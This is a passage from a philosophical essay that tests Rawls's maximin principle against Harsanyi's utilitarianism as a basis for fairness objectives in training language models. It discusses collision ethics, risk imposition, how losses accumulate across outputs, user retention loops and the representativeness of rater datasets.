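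He also considered the objection that more people are likely to die. He answered in part that any moral rule gives counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. That may be true, but some counterintuitive results are less acceptable than others, and following the rule here sacrifices nearly three lives for a small improvement in one probability.

Keeling (2017), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, rejects Leben's answer, partly because of what the algorithm counts as an outcome. Rawls's parties choose among shares of primary goods. Survival is plausibly a primary good, but a probability of survival is a gamble on one. If the outcomes are instead living and dying, the worst outcome is death whichever action the car takes, and the maximin rule ranks the two actions equally.

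Keeling also draws on the Archimedean property, an axiom used in expected utility theory. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the axiom requires that a gamble between A and C is still better than B when the chance of C is small enough. Maximin violates this because any chance of C, however small, makes C the gamble's worst case. Harsanyi made much the same complaint in 1975 with the example of a person choosing between a dull job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Maximin forbids the flight, however unlikely a crash is.

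Keeling quotes Leben's remark that people in the original position have an equal chance of being each of those involved. Someone who accepts those odds can calculate their own chance of survival by dividing the expected number of survivors by five. That chance is about 24 per cent if the car slows down and 79 per cent if it swerves, so a self-interested person who wanted to live would choose to swerve. Rawls denied his parties any such probabilities, so Leben's setting lacks one of the features that made maximin plausible in the original position.

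Worst-group training also treats a group's expected reward as if it were an outcome, when it is an average over possible outcomes. An expected reward of 0.45 might come from answers that are all mediocre, or from answers that are mostly good and a few that are disastrous. Anyone who invokes the worst case should say whether they mean the lowest group average or the worst outcome a person could get.

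### Rawls and Harsanyi on scale

Rawls would not have applied maximin to a collision between five people and a car. He said as much in reply to Harsanyi, who had written his critique in May 1973. Rawls answered parts of it in 1974, and Harsanyi added a postscript before the critique appeared in 1975 as *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*

Harsanyi described a doctor with two patients who are critically ill with pneumonia, and enough antibiotic for only one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain several more months from the drug. Harsanyi claimed that the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, because he is less fortunate, and that common sense favors the patient who can recover. In another case, society can spend a surplus either on teaching higher mathematics to an exceptionally gifted person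 or on training that would bring a severely disabled person a trivial improvement.

Rawls replied that maximin was never meant for a doctor's treatment of patients or a university's treatment of students. "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle", he wrote. Harsanyi called this a "singularly inept defense", since anyone can enlarge the examples. A whole society has to decide whether scarce medical resources should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly sick, and in a large country the decision affects several hundred thousand people. Harsanyi asked whether Rawls thought different moral principles applied above a certain number of people and, if so, what moral consideration could fix that number.

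The number of people affected is a poor test of whether maximin applies, and Rawls's three conditions don't require it. A choice by one person whose life depends on a small guaranteed amount can meet them, while a choice of background music by ten million people does not, because the worst song is easy to put up with. Decisions that affect many people may meet the conditions more often because they tend to involve more ignorance and higher stakes.

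This answers Harsanyi's question about *x*, but his enlarged case still counts against maximin. Suppose a health service has equal numbers of hopelessly sick patients and patients with a treatable illness, and can give priority to either group. The table gives invented figures for how long a patient in each group would live.

| Priority | Hopelessly sick | Treatable |
|---|---|---|
| The sickest | 4 months | 5 years |
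| Those who benefit most | 2 months | 25 years |

Maximin gives priority to the sickest patients, because they would then live four months instead of two. A person who knew only that they would be one of these patients would have an even chance of being in either group, so the probabilities are known. Almost anyone guaranteed four months would still care a great deal about living 25 years instead of five. Two months is an outcome that one can hardly accept, but four months is not much better, so maximin does not secure a satisfactory minimum. The conditions fail just as clearly for two patients as for 200,000.

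(Harsanyi's original case is less clear than he suggested. Without the drug either patient will presumably die, so if the result is how much longer each person lives, someone gets almost nothing under both options. The minimum is then roughly equal, and Leben's way of breaking ties would give the drug to the patient who can recover. Harsanyi's verdict requires the cancer patient to count as worse off in some wider sense.)

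Rawls could say that by "macro" he meant a kind of subject, not a number of people. His principles apply to basic institutions, which include the form of the family but not a stadium full of people, even though a single family is much smaller. This makes the boundary less arbitrary, but a health service's priorities could well count as macro, and maximin would still give a bad answer there.

Harsanyi thought it would be surprising if the basic principles of morality took different forms for large and small groups, but that assumption can also be challenged. Gustafsson uses models of individual choice to argue that the parties would reject the difference principle. In *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019) object that such models assume that individual rationality scales up to collective choices, which they think begs the question in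 favour of utilitarianism. A rule that is sensible for one person's gambles, whether maximin or the average, may therefore need a separate defence before a developer applies it to everyone.

Although Harsanyi criticised maximin, he allowed that it could be a useful approximation in some large-scale problems, as long as its results stayed close to those of maximising utility. An economist setting income tax, for example, can use maximin without comparing everyone's utilities in detail. If maximin gives a top rate of 50 per cent, a utilitarian can infer that the right rate is probably a little lower.

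### Permanence, influence and justification

Besides the three conditions, Rawls relied on the fact that the parties' choice is permanent, shapes everyone's later prospects and needs a justification that others can accept. (Rawls also had a condition called "finality", but it means something else: principles of justice override law, custom and self-interest.)

A training objective is much easier to replace. Suppose an objective gives some group one unit of benefit less each month than the alternative would. If the developer notices after four months and releases a corrected model two months later, the group loses six units. If the arrangement were permanent, a person who lived under it for fifty years would lose 600. Being able to revise the objective therefore weakens the case for extreme caution, at least where losses are small and build up slowly.

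Revising the model helps less with sudden harms. A user who has taken a dangerous dose gains nothing from next year's model. Revision also depends on someone noticing the problem, and problems in a small group with few raters may go unnoticed for a long time. The next model may have the same problem if the developer reuses the ratings and the objective. The affected person's ability to recover is what counts, and it differs between the levels. Someone who gets a long-winded answer can ask for a shorter one immediately, but someone who has learned from bad explanations for a year can't recover that time.

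The influence of a training objective is also hard to compare with that of a constitution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, basic institutions have profound effects on people's circumstances, aims, characters and future prospects. An objective that makes answers slightly longer has no such effects, but one that determined how a model gave career advice to most of a country's students might.

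The comparison is strongest on justification. Rawls wrote that the parties' choice must seem reasonable to their descendants, whose rights it will deeply affect. A developer similarly chooses for people who had no say. Rawls also required principles of justice to be public, so that citizens know the basis on which they cooperate. Few users know what objective a developer used, and a developer who appeals to Rawls should be ready to tell them.

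But the duty to justify a choice doesn't automatically favour the worst-off. Rawls argued that sacrificing someone's interests for a greater total treats that person merely as a means. Harsanyi replied that, if so, sacrificing someone's important need to meet another person's trivial one treats them as a means even more. A developer who accepts a worst-group objective has to justify it to the users who lose by it, and if their losses are large, a slight gain for another group will not satisfy them.

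### AI and the basic structure of society

Unlike the maximin rule, Rawls's principles have a definite subject, the basic structure of society, so some writers doubt whether they apply to AI systems at all. An article from the Prindle Institute (2026) starts from this restriction and goes on to argue that algorithms may always be somewhat unfair because of how they work.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the restriction by saying that basic institutions are both profoundly influential and necessary to social cooperation. No lasting society can do without some rules of property, some way of resolving disputes and some form of the family. Religion has often been just as influential, but many societies manage without religious institutions, so it is not part of the basic structure. Language models fail the test of necessity too, because societies cooperated without them until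 very recently and popularity alone would not make them necessary.

A model can become part of an institution that does pass the test. If a government used one system to set everyone's taxes and benefits, the system's objective would affect how the economy distributes income. The difference principle would then be relevant, but it would apply to the combined effect of taxes, benefits, wages and everything else. Maximising the minimum inside one system could still lower the minimum overall, as it did for Ann and Bob. A general assistant that answers questions about sleep and rice is very different from such a system.

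*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* applies Rawls to AI more directly. It draws on his principle of equal liberties to conclude that efficiency cannot justify AI practices that undermine basic rights and liberties. A developer could respect such a limit under either an average or a worst-group objective by ruling out certain outputs regardless of their ratings.

Most developers are private companies, so Rawls's principles might seem not to apply to their choices. Legal philosophers have had a similar argument about private law, the rules that govern dealings between individuals. In the *Virginia Law Review*, Samuel Freeman describes the view of David Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kevin Kordana that the principles, including the difference principle, should determine the law of property, contract and torts. Freeman and Samuel Scheffler have defended similar views with modest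 departures.

If they are right, private ownership is no barrier to applying Rawls's principles. But their claim is about the rules of contract law, and it doesn't require each person who signs a contract to maximise the position of the worst-off. By analogy, Rawls's principles could guide laws about who pays when a model causes harm, or what developers must test before release. A company choosing between an average and a worst-group objective under those laws would still have to show that its choice meets the three conditions, or defend the objective on other grounds.

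## How small losses add up across outputs

A slightly long answer takes a reader a few extra seconds. The objective that made it long also shapes millions of other answers, so a developer needs to know whether such losses cancel out or add up, and who bears them.

### When losses cancel and when they build up

Suppose one training objective gives members of a group an average of 0.01 fewer units of benefit per output than an alternative would. The difference varies from output to output, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1, so some outputs suit a person better than the alternative would have and others suit them worse.

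If the outputs are independent, the expected total after *n* outputs is −0.01*n*, and its standard deviation is √*n*. The last column of the table assumes that totals follow a bell curve.

| Outputs | Expected total | Standard deviation | Chance that the total is a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | 1 | 50.4% |
| 100 | −1 | 10 | 54% |
| 10,000 | −100 | 100 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | −10,000 | 1,000 | almost 100% |

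The expected loss grows in proportion to the number of outputs, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number, so a loss that is undetectable in a hundred outputs becomes obvious in a million.

Without the average loss, only noise moves the total. After a million outputs, the total is typically within 1,000 units of zero. That is at most 0.001 per output, compared with 0.1 per output after a hundred outputs.

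A member of the group who receives 20 outputs a day receives 7,300 in a year. Their expected loss is 73 units, with a standard deviation of about 85, so roughly one member in five has a net gain for the year. If a unit is a minute of reading, the average member loses a little over an hour, and a group of 10,000 people loses about 12,000 hours. That is a good reason to fix the problem, but it doesn't meet Rawls's condition about outcomes one can hardly accept, because no one person bears the whole loss.

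The picture changes if a person's outputs are correlated. When every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) is

*n* × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

Suppose each output's loss has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation ρ between any two losses is only 0.01. The total loss over a million outputs then has a standard deviation of about 100,000, compared with 1,000 if the losses were independent. The standard deviation of the average loss never falls below 0.1, so averaging over a million correlated outputs reduces the variation no more than averaging over 100 independent ones.

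A correlation of this size arises if members of the group differ slightly but persistently. Suppose members' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 0.1 around the group average of −0.01. A member one standard deviation below the group average loses 0.11 on each output, or about 800 units a year. A member one standard deviation above it gains about 660 a year. The member who loses might be a slow reader who finds long answers a nuisance every time. A worst-group objective uses only the group's average, which is close to zero.

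### Thoma's moral proxy problem

If small risks even out over many outputs, a developer might conclude that caution about each one is a mistake. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) argues carefully for a conclusion of this kind and explains why it might not hold for everyone.

Machines such as self-driving cars make decisions on behalf of human beings. The moral proxy problem is to say whose proxy a machine should be. It could be a proxy for what Thoma calls low-level agents, such as its user or the person who would otherwise have made the decision, or for high-level agents, such as designers and regulators, who determine how large numbers of machines behave. Thoma argues that the answer matters in practice when choices involve risk, because the right choice in one case may not be right across a thousand similar cases.

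Designers normally build a machine to maximise an expected score, which makes it risk neutral. People are often more cautious, and might prefer a certain £100 to an even chance of £300, although the gamble is worth £150 on average. One explanation is that the first £100 is worth more to them than the next £200. Thoma is interested in caution that this doesn't explain, so she uses examples about numbers of lives, each of which is equally valuable.

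In the first example, a rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. A risk-neutral centre chooses the second accident, because the expected number of people saved there is 1.5. Thoma thinks that many people would choose the first and that doing so is neither irrational nor immoral.

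Now suppose a designer must make a hundred such choices at once, all in the same way. The cautious policy saves exactly 100 people. The risky policy saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance that it saves fewer than 100 at under half a per cent (the exact figure is about 0.04 per cent). The cautious policy is therefore almost certain to save fewer people, and choosing it looks unreasonable.

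In her second example, a car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. Staying in lane has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing that person, while changing lanes has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two people in another car. A driver might reasonably stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such situations, though, staying in lane kills about 300 people and changing lanes about 200, with only a 0.7 per cent chance that changing lanes kills more than 250.

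Thoma doesn't call anyone inconsistent, because different people face the two choices. A rescue coordinator may face one such dilemma in a career, while the designer decides all of them. The cautious coordinator also wouldn't agree to the designer's policy just to coordinate with other rescue centres, because their decisions don't affect the odds at this one.

A designer who copies individuals' caution accepts more deaths overall. Imposing risk neutrality avoids those deaths, but it overrides people on a matter where reasonable people differ and leaves users to live with choices they would not have made. Letting users set their own attitude to risk respects that disagreement but brings back the extra deaths. Thoma suspects that the right answer depends on the context.

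The number of choices needed for the risks to even out depends on the odds. Thoma also considers a version in which the second accident offers only a 34 per cent chance of saving three people. The risky policy is still better on average, at 1.02 lives per choice. But after a hundred choices, it has about a 46 per cent chance of having saved fewer people than the cautious policy, and this chance falls to 1 per cent only after roughly 27,000 choices.

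The case for risk neutrality is stronger for language models than for these examples, because a regular user receives thousands of replies, whereas a driver seldom meets a potential collision. That user already faces the compound choice, so for everyday answers the user and the designer have much the same reason to be risk neutral. Their reasons differ for rare, serious questions, such as whether a symptom needs a doctor, because a user may ask such a question only once, while the model answers it for a great many people.

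Even there, reasonable caution is much less extreme than maximin. Under maximin, the rescue team would go to the first accident even if it had a 99 per cent chance of saving a hundred people at the second.

The argument also leaves out who bears the losses. Thoma acknowledges that expected utility theory ignores how fairly risks are shared, the issue in the earlier coin flip between Ann and Bob, but she sets the problem aside. It matters a great deal for reward learning. If a group loses 0.01 on every output, the large number of outputs that makes the designer's overall gain almost certain also makes the group's loss almost certain. Risk neutrality is a good policy for gambles that even out for each person, but here the group's losses add up.

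### What happens when Thoma's assumptions fail

Thoma assumes that the machine can assign precise probabilities and that the cases are independent. Suppose instead that all hundred rescues at the second kind of accident depend on the same piece of equipment, which has an even chance of being faulty. The risky policy then saves either 300 people or nobody. It still saves 150 on average, but the chance of doing worse than the cautious policy rises from 0.04 per cent to 50 per cent. The designer now faces the same kind of gamble as the coordinator, with a hundred times as much at stake, so caution is reasonable again.

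Mistaken probabilities have a similar effect. If the team's true chance of success is either 25 or 75 per cent and the designer doesn't know which, the risky policy will save about 75 or 225 people. Repeating the choice evens out the luck in each rescue, but the error in the estimate affects every rescue in the same direction. The designer doesn't need a precise figure, though, because the risky policy has the higher average whenever the chance of success exceeds one in three. An estimated range of 40 to 80 per cent would be enough.

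A single policy produces all of a language model's answers, so its errors are rarely independent. If it has learned a wrong dose for some medicine, it may repeat the error to everyone who asks, and if it tends to be wordy, many of its answers will be too long. Averaging over many answers evens out the accidental differences between them, but not the faults that the policy repeats.

### Maximin on each output and maximin overall

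The total benefit of a thousand outputs is the sum of the benefits of each, so if the choices don't affect one another, a developer who maximises the total on every output also maximises it overall. Maximising the minimum on every output doesn't guarantee the highest minimum overall. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved a related theorem. If a rule for choosing among distributions of utility satisfies a linearity condition and never passes over an option that everyone could agree is better, it must be utilitarian. A second theorem replaces linearity with concavity and adds independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the rule must then be either utilitarian or egalitarian. Myerson interprets the linearity and concavity conditions in terms of whether society evaluates welfare before or after uncertainty is resolved, a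 choice that anyone who maximises the minimum has to make.

Suppose a model answers two prompts for Ann and Bob. Each time it can give an equal reply, worth 2 to each of them, or an unequal one, worth 1 to one person and 5 to the other. Two unequal replies leave someone worse off than two equal ones only if the same person loses both times. The totals in the table list Ann first.

| Who gets 1 from the unequal replies | Two unequal replies | Two equal replies | Maximin on each output | Worst-group objective |
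|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, then Bob | (6, 6) | (4, 4) | Equal | Unequal |
| Ann both times | (2, 10) | (4, 4) | Equal | Equal |

In both cases, maximin on each output selects the equal replies and the average objective selects the unequal ones. In the first case maximin leaves both people worse off, as it did with the specialised replies earlier, but in the second it protects Ann, who would otherwise have only 2.

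The worst-group objective takes its minimum after averaging, so it handles both cases well if Ann and Bob stand for two groups. In the first case, the unequal replies score higher because they give each group an average of 3 per output, against 2 for the equal ones. In the second, the equal replies score higher because the unequal ones give Ann's group an average of 1. If Ann and Bob belonged to the same group, though, the unequal replies would average 3 in both cases, and the objective would not protect Ann.

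Most real cases lie between these two. If Ann gets the worse side of a fraction *f* of the unequal replies, her average is 5 − 4*f*. This is below the 2 she would get from equal replies only if *f* is more than 0.75, so even if she loses 60 per cent of the time, the unequal replies are better for her. If a coin toss decided who lost each time, the chance that either of them would have less after a hundred unequal replies than after a hundred equal ones would be under one in a million.

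*Not in My Backyard! Temporal Voting Over Public Chores* (2025) examines repeated votes on unwelcome projects, in which the same people can keep losing. Suppose 51 people always object to one project and 50 always object to the other. Choosing the project with fewer objections every time minimises the total number of objections, but the same 50 people always lose. Alternating between the projects would raise the total by 1 per cent and halve the burden on those 50.

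A rule applied to one decision at a time cannot find this solution unless it keeps a record of who has lost. *Temporal Elections* (2024) measures egalitarian welfare by the total that the least satisfied voter receives over the whole sequence, and proves that finding the best sequence is computationally hard even in simple settings. With randomisation, which a language model's policy already uses, maximising the worst-off person's expected total becomes a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently.

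A system can also adjust as it goes. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses local electricity grids that cannot accept all the power from people's solar panels. The operator could minimise either the total power lost or the largest cut that anyone suffers. Because each household's place on the grid is fixed, minimising the total may mean cutting off the same household every sunny afternoon. Hall and colleagues argue that systems which measure results and respond to them can distribute welfare over time as well as between people. A developer with user accounts could do something similar by noticing when a person keeps getting answers that don't suit them, instead of making every answer a compromise.

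### When a badly served group leaves

So far the groups have stayed the same size. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when people who get poor results stop using a system and so stop supplying it with data. In their model, each group changes from one round of training to the next according to

users next round = users now × share who stay + new users.

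As a group's average loss rises, a smaller share of its members stays. The developer retrains on those who remain, so a shrinking group has less influence and therefore gets worse results.

Their simplest example has two groups and a model that must give everyone the same number. One group wants −1, the other wants 1, and each person's loss is the squared distance from the number they want. When the groups are the same size, the average loss is lowest at 0, where both groups have the same loss. But this balance is unstable if the share of each group that stays each round is e^(−loss). Near the balance, their equations imply that any difference in size between the groups grows by about 10 per cent a round, doubling about every seven rounds. Eventually the model gives one group exactly the number it wants.

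Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier serving two groups that began with 1,000 users each and gained 1,000 each per round. It was about equally accurate for both at first. Random fluctuations then created an imbalance between the groups, and after 500 rounds almost none of the data came from one of them. In most runs, the classifier's accuracy for that group fell sharply after about 300 rounds.

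Their remedy is a form of robust optimisation that works without group labels. It trains the model for the least favourable population within a certain distance of the one in the data. In practice, it ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold and penalises the others by the square of the excess. Accuracy for the minority stayed at about 80 per cent in the same simulation.

For a test with people, the researchers trained ten simple autocomplete systems on tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English, using five mixtures of the dialects and two training methods. The full dataset had 366,361 tweets. A thousand paid workers each retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one system, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. For the minority dialect, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share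 who would keep using the system from 70 to 85 per cent. Results for the majority dialect fell only slightly.

A 15-point difference in retention compounds over successive rounds. If 70 per cent of users stay each round, a group settles at about 3.3 times its number of new users per round. If 85 per cent stay, it settles at about 6.7 times, twice as large. Like Hashimoto and colleagues' own long-run figures, these are projections, because the experiment recorded what workers said after one session and did not follow them over time. The workers also typed tweets they had been given, and may not have spoken the dialect themselves.

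Hashimoto and colleagues describe their work as a direct instantiation of Rawls's theory of distributive justice, but their argument doesn't depend on his three conditions. A utilitarian who counted everyone who might use the system, including people who had left, would have the same reason to stop the loop. Average-loss training goes wrong here partly because people leave after it serves them badly, and the average then excludes them.

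The loop also requires the training data to come from users. A developer who pays a fixed panel of raters won't lose a group's raters when members of that group stop using the model. The risk is greater for a developer who trains on feedback from ordinary use.

Robust training also gives extra weight to examples that are noisy or submitted in bad faith. Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using their approach for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, where the people with the highest losses may not be those who have suffered discrimination.

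Liu and others found that fairness constraints imposed at one moment do not ensure fairness over time. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) modelled how the shares of two groups among a system's users change under different fairness criteria, allowing for different reasons to stay. People may keep using speaker verification if it recognises them correctly, but a loan applicant may stay only if the loan is approved. A lender that made equally few mistakes about two groups could therefore still lose one of them if it correctly refused more of that group's members.

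### When several systems fail the same people

Leaving a bad service helps only if another one is better. Suppose five services each fail 10 per cent of people. If their failures are independent, all five will fail about ten people in a million. If they all fail the same people, all five will fail 100,000 in a million. The average is half a failure per person in both cases, so neither the average nor any single service's failure rate shows the difference.

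Much weaker overlap still matters. If a tenth of the population has a 50 per cent chance of failure with each service, and everyone else has about a 5.6 per cent chance, each service still fails 10 per cent of people overall. But all five fail about 3,100 people in a million, about 300 times as many as if failures were independent. Failures could overlap this way if the services used the same underlying model, or if their developers hired similar raters.

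This weakens the protection a worst-group objective can offer. Each developer might raise the lowest group average in its own data while all five continued to fail people spread thinly across the groups. Retention figures could hide the problem too, because people with nowhere better to go may stay. The published reply to Franke, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness*, suggests that taxing billionaires or paying everyone a basic income may do more about inequality than applying the difference principle to each algorithm separately. A basic income would at least reach the people all five services fail, without anyone having to identify them first.

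## Are the probabilities unavailable?

Rawls's first condition holds when a chooser cannot estimate probabilities, or can do so only with very little confidence. Someone choosing a training objective may not know which group of raters they will resemble, how often an output will harm them, or what years of widespread use will do to society. A survey can measure the size of a group, and tests can put an upper bound on the rate of harm, but the effects on society are much harder to estimate. Much of Rawls's dispute with Harsanyi was about this condition, though Rawls later gave it a minor role.

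### Who rates and who uses

The size of a group is fairly easy to estimate. If 10 per cent of a random sample of 1,500 raters prefer short answers, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,500), or about 0.8 percentage points, so the true share almost certainly lies between 8 and 12 per cent.

Getting a random sample is the hard part. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) compares three public datasets of ratings: HH, an early set for training helpful and harmless assistants; PRISM, an academic project begun at Oxford; and the paper's own dataset, Community Alignment.

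| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Median per rater | Not in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | 169,352 | unknown | 0% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 19 | 1% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 67 | 66% |

With 115 raters, a dataset has about a 31 per cent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population. Newer datasets are larger and record more about their raters. PRISM's developers recruited paid workers from 33 underrepresented countries, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Community Alignment includes 2,215 raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity across five countries. Commercial developers disclose much less. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis which found that reports on major models almost stopped describing raters' backgrounds after 2022. Outsiders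 therefore can't check whose preferences shaped a model, even if its developer can.

A large sample doesn't correct for skewed recruitment. Suppose members of a group are half as likely as other people to sign up as raters. A group with a true share of 10 per cent then supplies about 5.3 per cent of the raters, and the usual margin of error, from 4.1 to 6.4 per cent, excludes the true share. A developer who knows both shares can give each of these raters about twice the weight. This works for age or country, which datasets often record, but for difficulty reading or a rare illness, someone must first ask raters about it and find out how common it is among users.

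None of the three datasets is a sample of a model's users. Community Alignment's raters earned $28 to $90 an hour on a data-labelling platform. A developer can count its own accounts, but an account rarely shows what its owner needs. The developer also has to decide whether to count people or outputs. Suppose a tenth of users each send three times as many prompts as each other user. The probability of being in that group is a tenth for someone who might be any of the users, but a quarter for someone who might be the reader of a random output, because the group receives a quarter of the outputs.

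When no one has recorded the groups, a developer can infer them from the ratings, as MaxMin-RLHF does. Suppose one group picks the shorter answer 60 per cent of the time and the other picks it 40 per cent of the time. With 19 comparisons per rater, the algorithm will put about 19 per cent of raters in the wrong group, even if it has learned both groups' tastes perfectly. A group that makes up 10 per cent of raters will then appear to make up about 25 per cent. With 67 comparisons per rater, it will appear to make up about 14 per cent. The inferred shares also depend on how many groups the developer told the algorithm to find.

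A developer can know a group's size and still not know what it wants. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, raters can't express this disagreement. When models produced four answers in the ordinary way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15 per cent of sets. Asking for four answers that represented diverse values raised this to 60 per cent. In the table of objectives and circumstances, the developer is missing a result in a cell rather than the probability of a column, so a survey of group sizes wouldn't supply it.

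### Ignorance by stipulation

Someone who uses Rawls's argument to defend the worst-group objective can reply that these measurements are irrelevant. Rawls stipulated that the parties lack probabilities, and his reason was moral. The veil of ignorance is meant to make the choice fair, and because it hides the circumstances of their society, the parties would not know the size of each group even if a survey could measure it accurately.

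Fairness is a good reason to hide a person's own group from them, but it is less clearly a reason to hide the sizes of the groups. A chooser who knows that 10 per cent of users like short answers, but not whether they are one of them, cannot rig the choice in their own favour. But they can still give that group less weight because they probably don't belong to it. Anyone who thinks a group's claims should not depend on its size therefore has a moral reason to hide the sizes too. That position is defensible, but hiding the sizes for that reason assumes part of what the argument was supposed to establish.

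The stipulation also applies equally to every choice, including the earlier one about background music for ten million people. If the thought experiment builds in ignorance, the first condition is met for every choice, so only the other two can separate the cases where maximin is sensible from those where it is absurd.

Without the stipulation, Rawls's standard for usable probabilities is fairly modest. He required them to have an objective basis in known facts, but that basis need not be observed frequencies. He objected to the principle of insufficient reason, which gives possibilities equal probabilities merely because no evidence distinguishes them. A reasonable survey of users would meet his standard.

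Rawls even described circumstances in which his parties could have objective probabilities. The economist F. Y. Edgeworth had argued that self-interested people would accept the principle of utility because, over many decisions, maximising utility each time would probably turn out best for each of them. Rawls answered that this holds only if the decisions are small, temporary in their effects and more or less independent, and if something spreads the benefits evenly. Removing a country's tariffs on food does not meet these conditions, because it may permanently shift the relative positions of landowners and industrial workers. He allowed that the argument might give the principle of utility a subordinate place in lesser questions of policy.

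Everyday answers from a language model are closer to Edgeworth's case than tariffs are. Each answer has a small effect, and a person who dislikes one may like the next. But if the same people prefer short answers on every prompt, the losses don't even out across people, and Rawls's objection applies to their case.

### Harsanyi's equal chances

Harsanyi's imagined chooser assumes an equal chance, 1/*n*, of being each of the *n* people in a society, so their expected utility is the society's average utility. A group with 10 per cent of the people gets 10 per cent of the weight. The model therefore supports an average objective that weights each group by its share of users, which may differ from its share of ratings.

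*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* gives two readings of the equal chances. They may be an application of the principle of insufficient reason, which Rawls rejected as a basis for such an important choice. Or they may express the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. On the moral reading, 1/*n* isn't an estimate, so a lack of evidence is no objection to it.

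Harsanyi also argued that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. If you choose the first, you are acting as though the candidate's chance of winning were at least one half. Similarly, he claimed, people who follow maximin act as though the worst possibility had a probability of one, or nearly one.

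An example with invented benefits shows how far this is true. Suppose 90 per cent of users belong to a majority and 10 per cent to a minority, and a developer can choose among three policies.

| Policy | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average | 10 | 4 | 9.40 |
| Compromise | 9.6 | 6 | 9.24 |
| Best for the worst-off group | 7 | 6.5 | 6.95 |

Maximin selects the last policy. A person who maximised expected benefit would choose it only if they thought their chance of belonging to the minority was above 84 per cent. If that policy gave the minority 6.01 instead of 6.5, maximin would still select it, but the person would have to put that chance above 99.6 per cent. Following maximin in every choice therefore implies near-certainty of the worst case, although a single choice may not.

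The inference from choices to probabilities depends on Harsanyi's postulates of rationality, and many people's choices violate them. Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, describes two coins. One is fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, but you don't know which. Many people would rather bet on the fair coin, whether the prize is for heads or for tails. By Harsanyi's reasoning, they must think the second coin has less than an even chance of landing heads and less than an even chance of landing tails, which is impossible. Experiments have found this kind of preference among students, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives. Followers of maximin can likewise deny that they hold a hidden belief about the worst case. Their choices may still be bad, as taking 6.01 over 6 when the majority loses 2.6 surely is.

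Rawls thought the parties could not justify to their descendants a gamble on unfounded probabilities. Harsanyi replied that if the original position had really happened, everyone except the worst-off person could complain that an ancestor had given undue priority to that person's interests.

Both complaints have some force, and we can compare them roughly by using the table to measure the difference between what each group gets and the most it could have had under any of the three policies. The minority's complaint against the policy with the best average is 2.5, and the majority's complaint against the worst-group policy is 3. The complaints against the compromise are only 0.4 and 0.5. A demand for justification therefore supports the compromise better than either extreme.

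Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, describes the disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls as one about timing. Harsanyi's rule treats people equally before anyone knows their position, but allows extreme inequality afterwards. Rawls's rule protects people from extreme deprivation afterwards, but does not account for how benefits are distributed above the minimum. Manski also quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who doubted that any rule could be fully acceptable to everyone, because people's lives are too different for them to understand one another fully.

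### A limited range of shares

A developer usually knows more than Rawls's parties and less than Harsanyi's chooser. The group robust method of Ramesh and colleagues trains for the worst of all possible mixtures of groups. A developer could instead consider only the mixtures consistent with the evidence and choose the policy with the highest average under the worst of them. Each of the three policies does worse as the minority grows, so the worst of these mixtures is the one with the largest minority.

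| Policy | Minority 8–12% | Minority 5–30% | Any share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average | **9.28** | 8.20 | 4.00 |
| Compromise | 9.17 | **8.52** | 6.00 |
| Best for the worst-off group | 6.94 | 6.85 | **6.50** |

The narrow range is about what a random sample of 1,500 people would give, and it leads to the same choice as a known share of 10 per cent. The wider range is more realistic when the developer has inferred the groups from a few ratings each, and it leads to the compromise. The worst-group policy is chosen only if the minority might make up more than 84 per cent of users, and a developer with any data is unlikely to be that uncertain about a minority.

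Gajdos and Kandil (2007), in *The ignorant observer*, reach a similar middle position without using data. They represent complete ignorance as the set of all possible probabilities of being each person. From a list of axioms they derive the rule

value = θ × lowest individual utility + (1 − θ) × average utility,

where θ runs from 0 to 1 and measures aversion to uncertainty. Harsanyi's rule is the case θ = 0 and Rawls's is θ = 1. A chooser with θ = 1 would be at least as happy to be the worst-off person for certain as to be completely ignorant of who they will be. Gajdos and Kandil find this attitude very implausible, and defend a value between the extremes. With the benefits in the example, any θ from about 0.08 to 0.82 selects the compromise.

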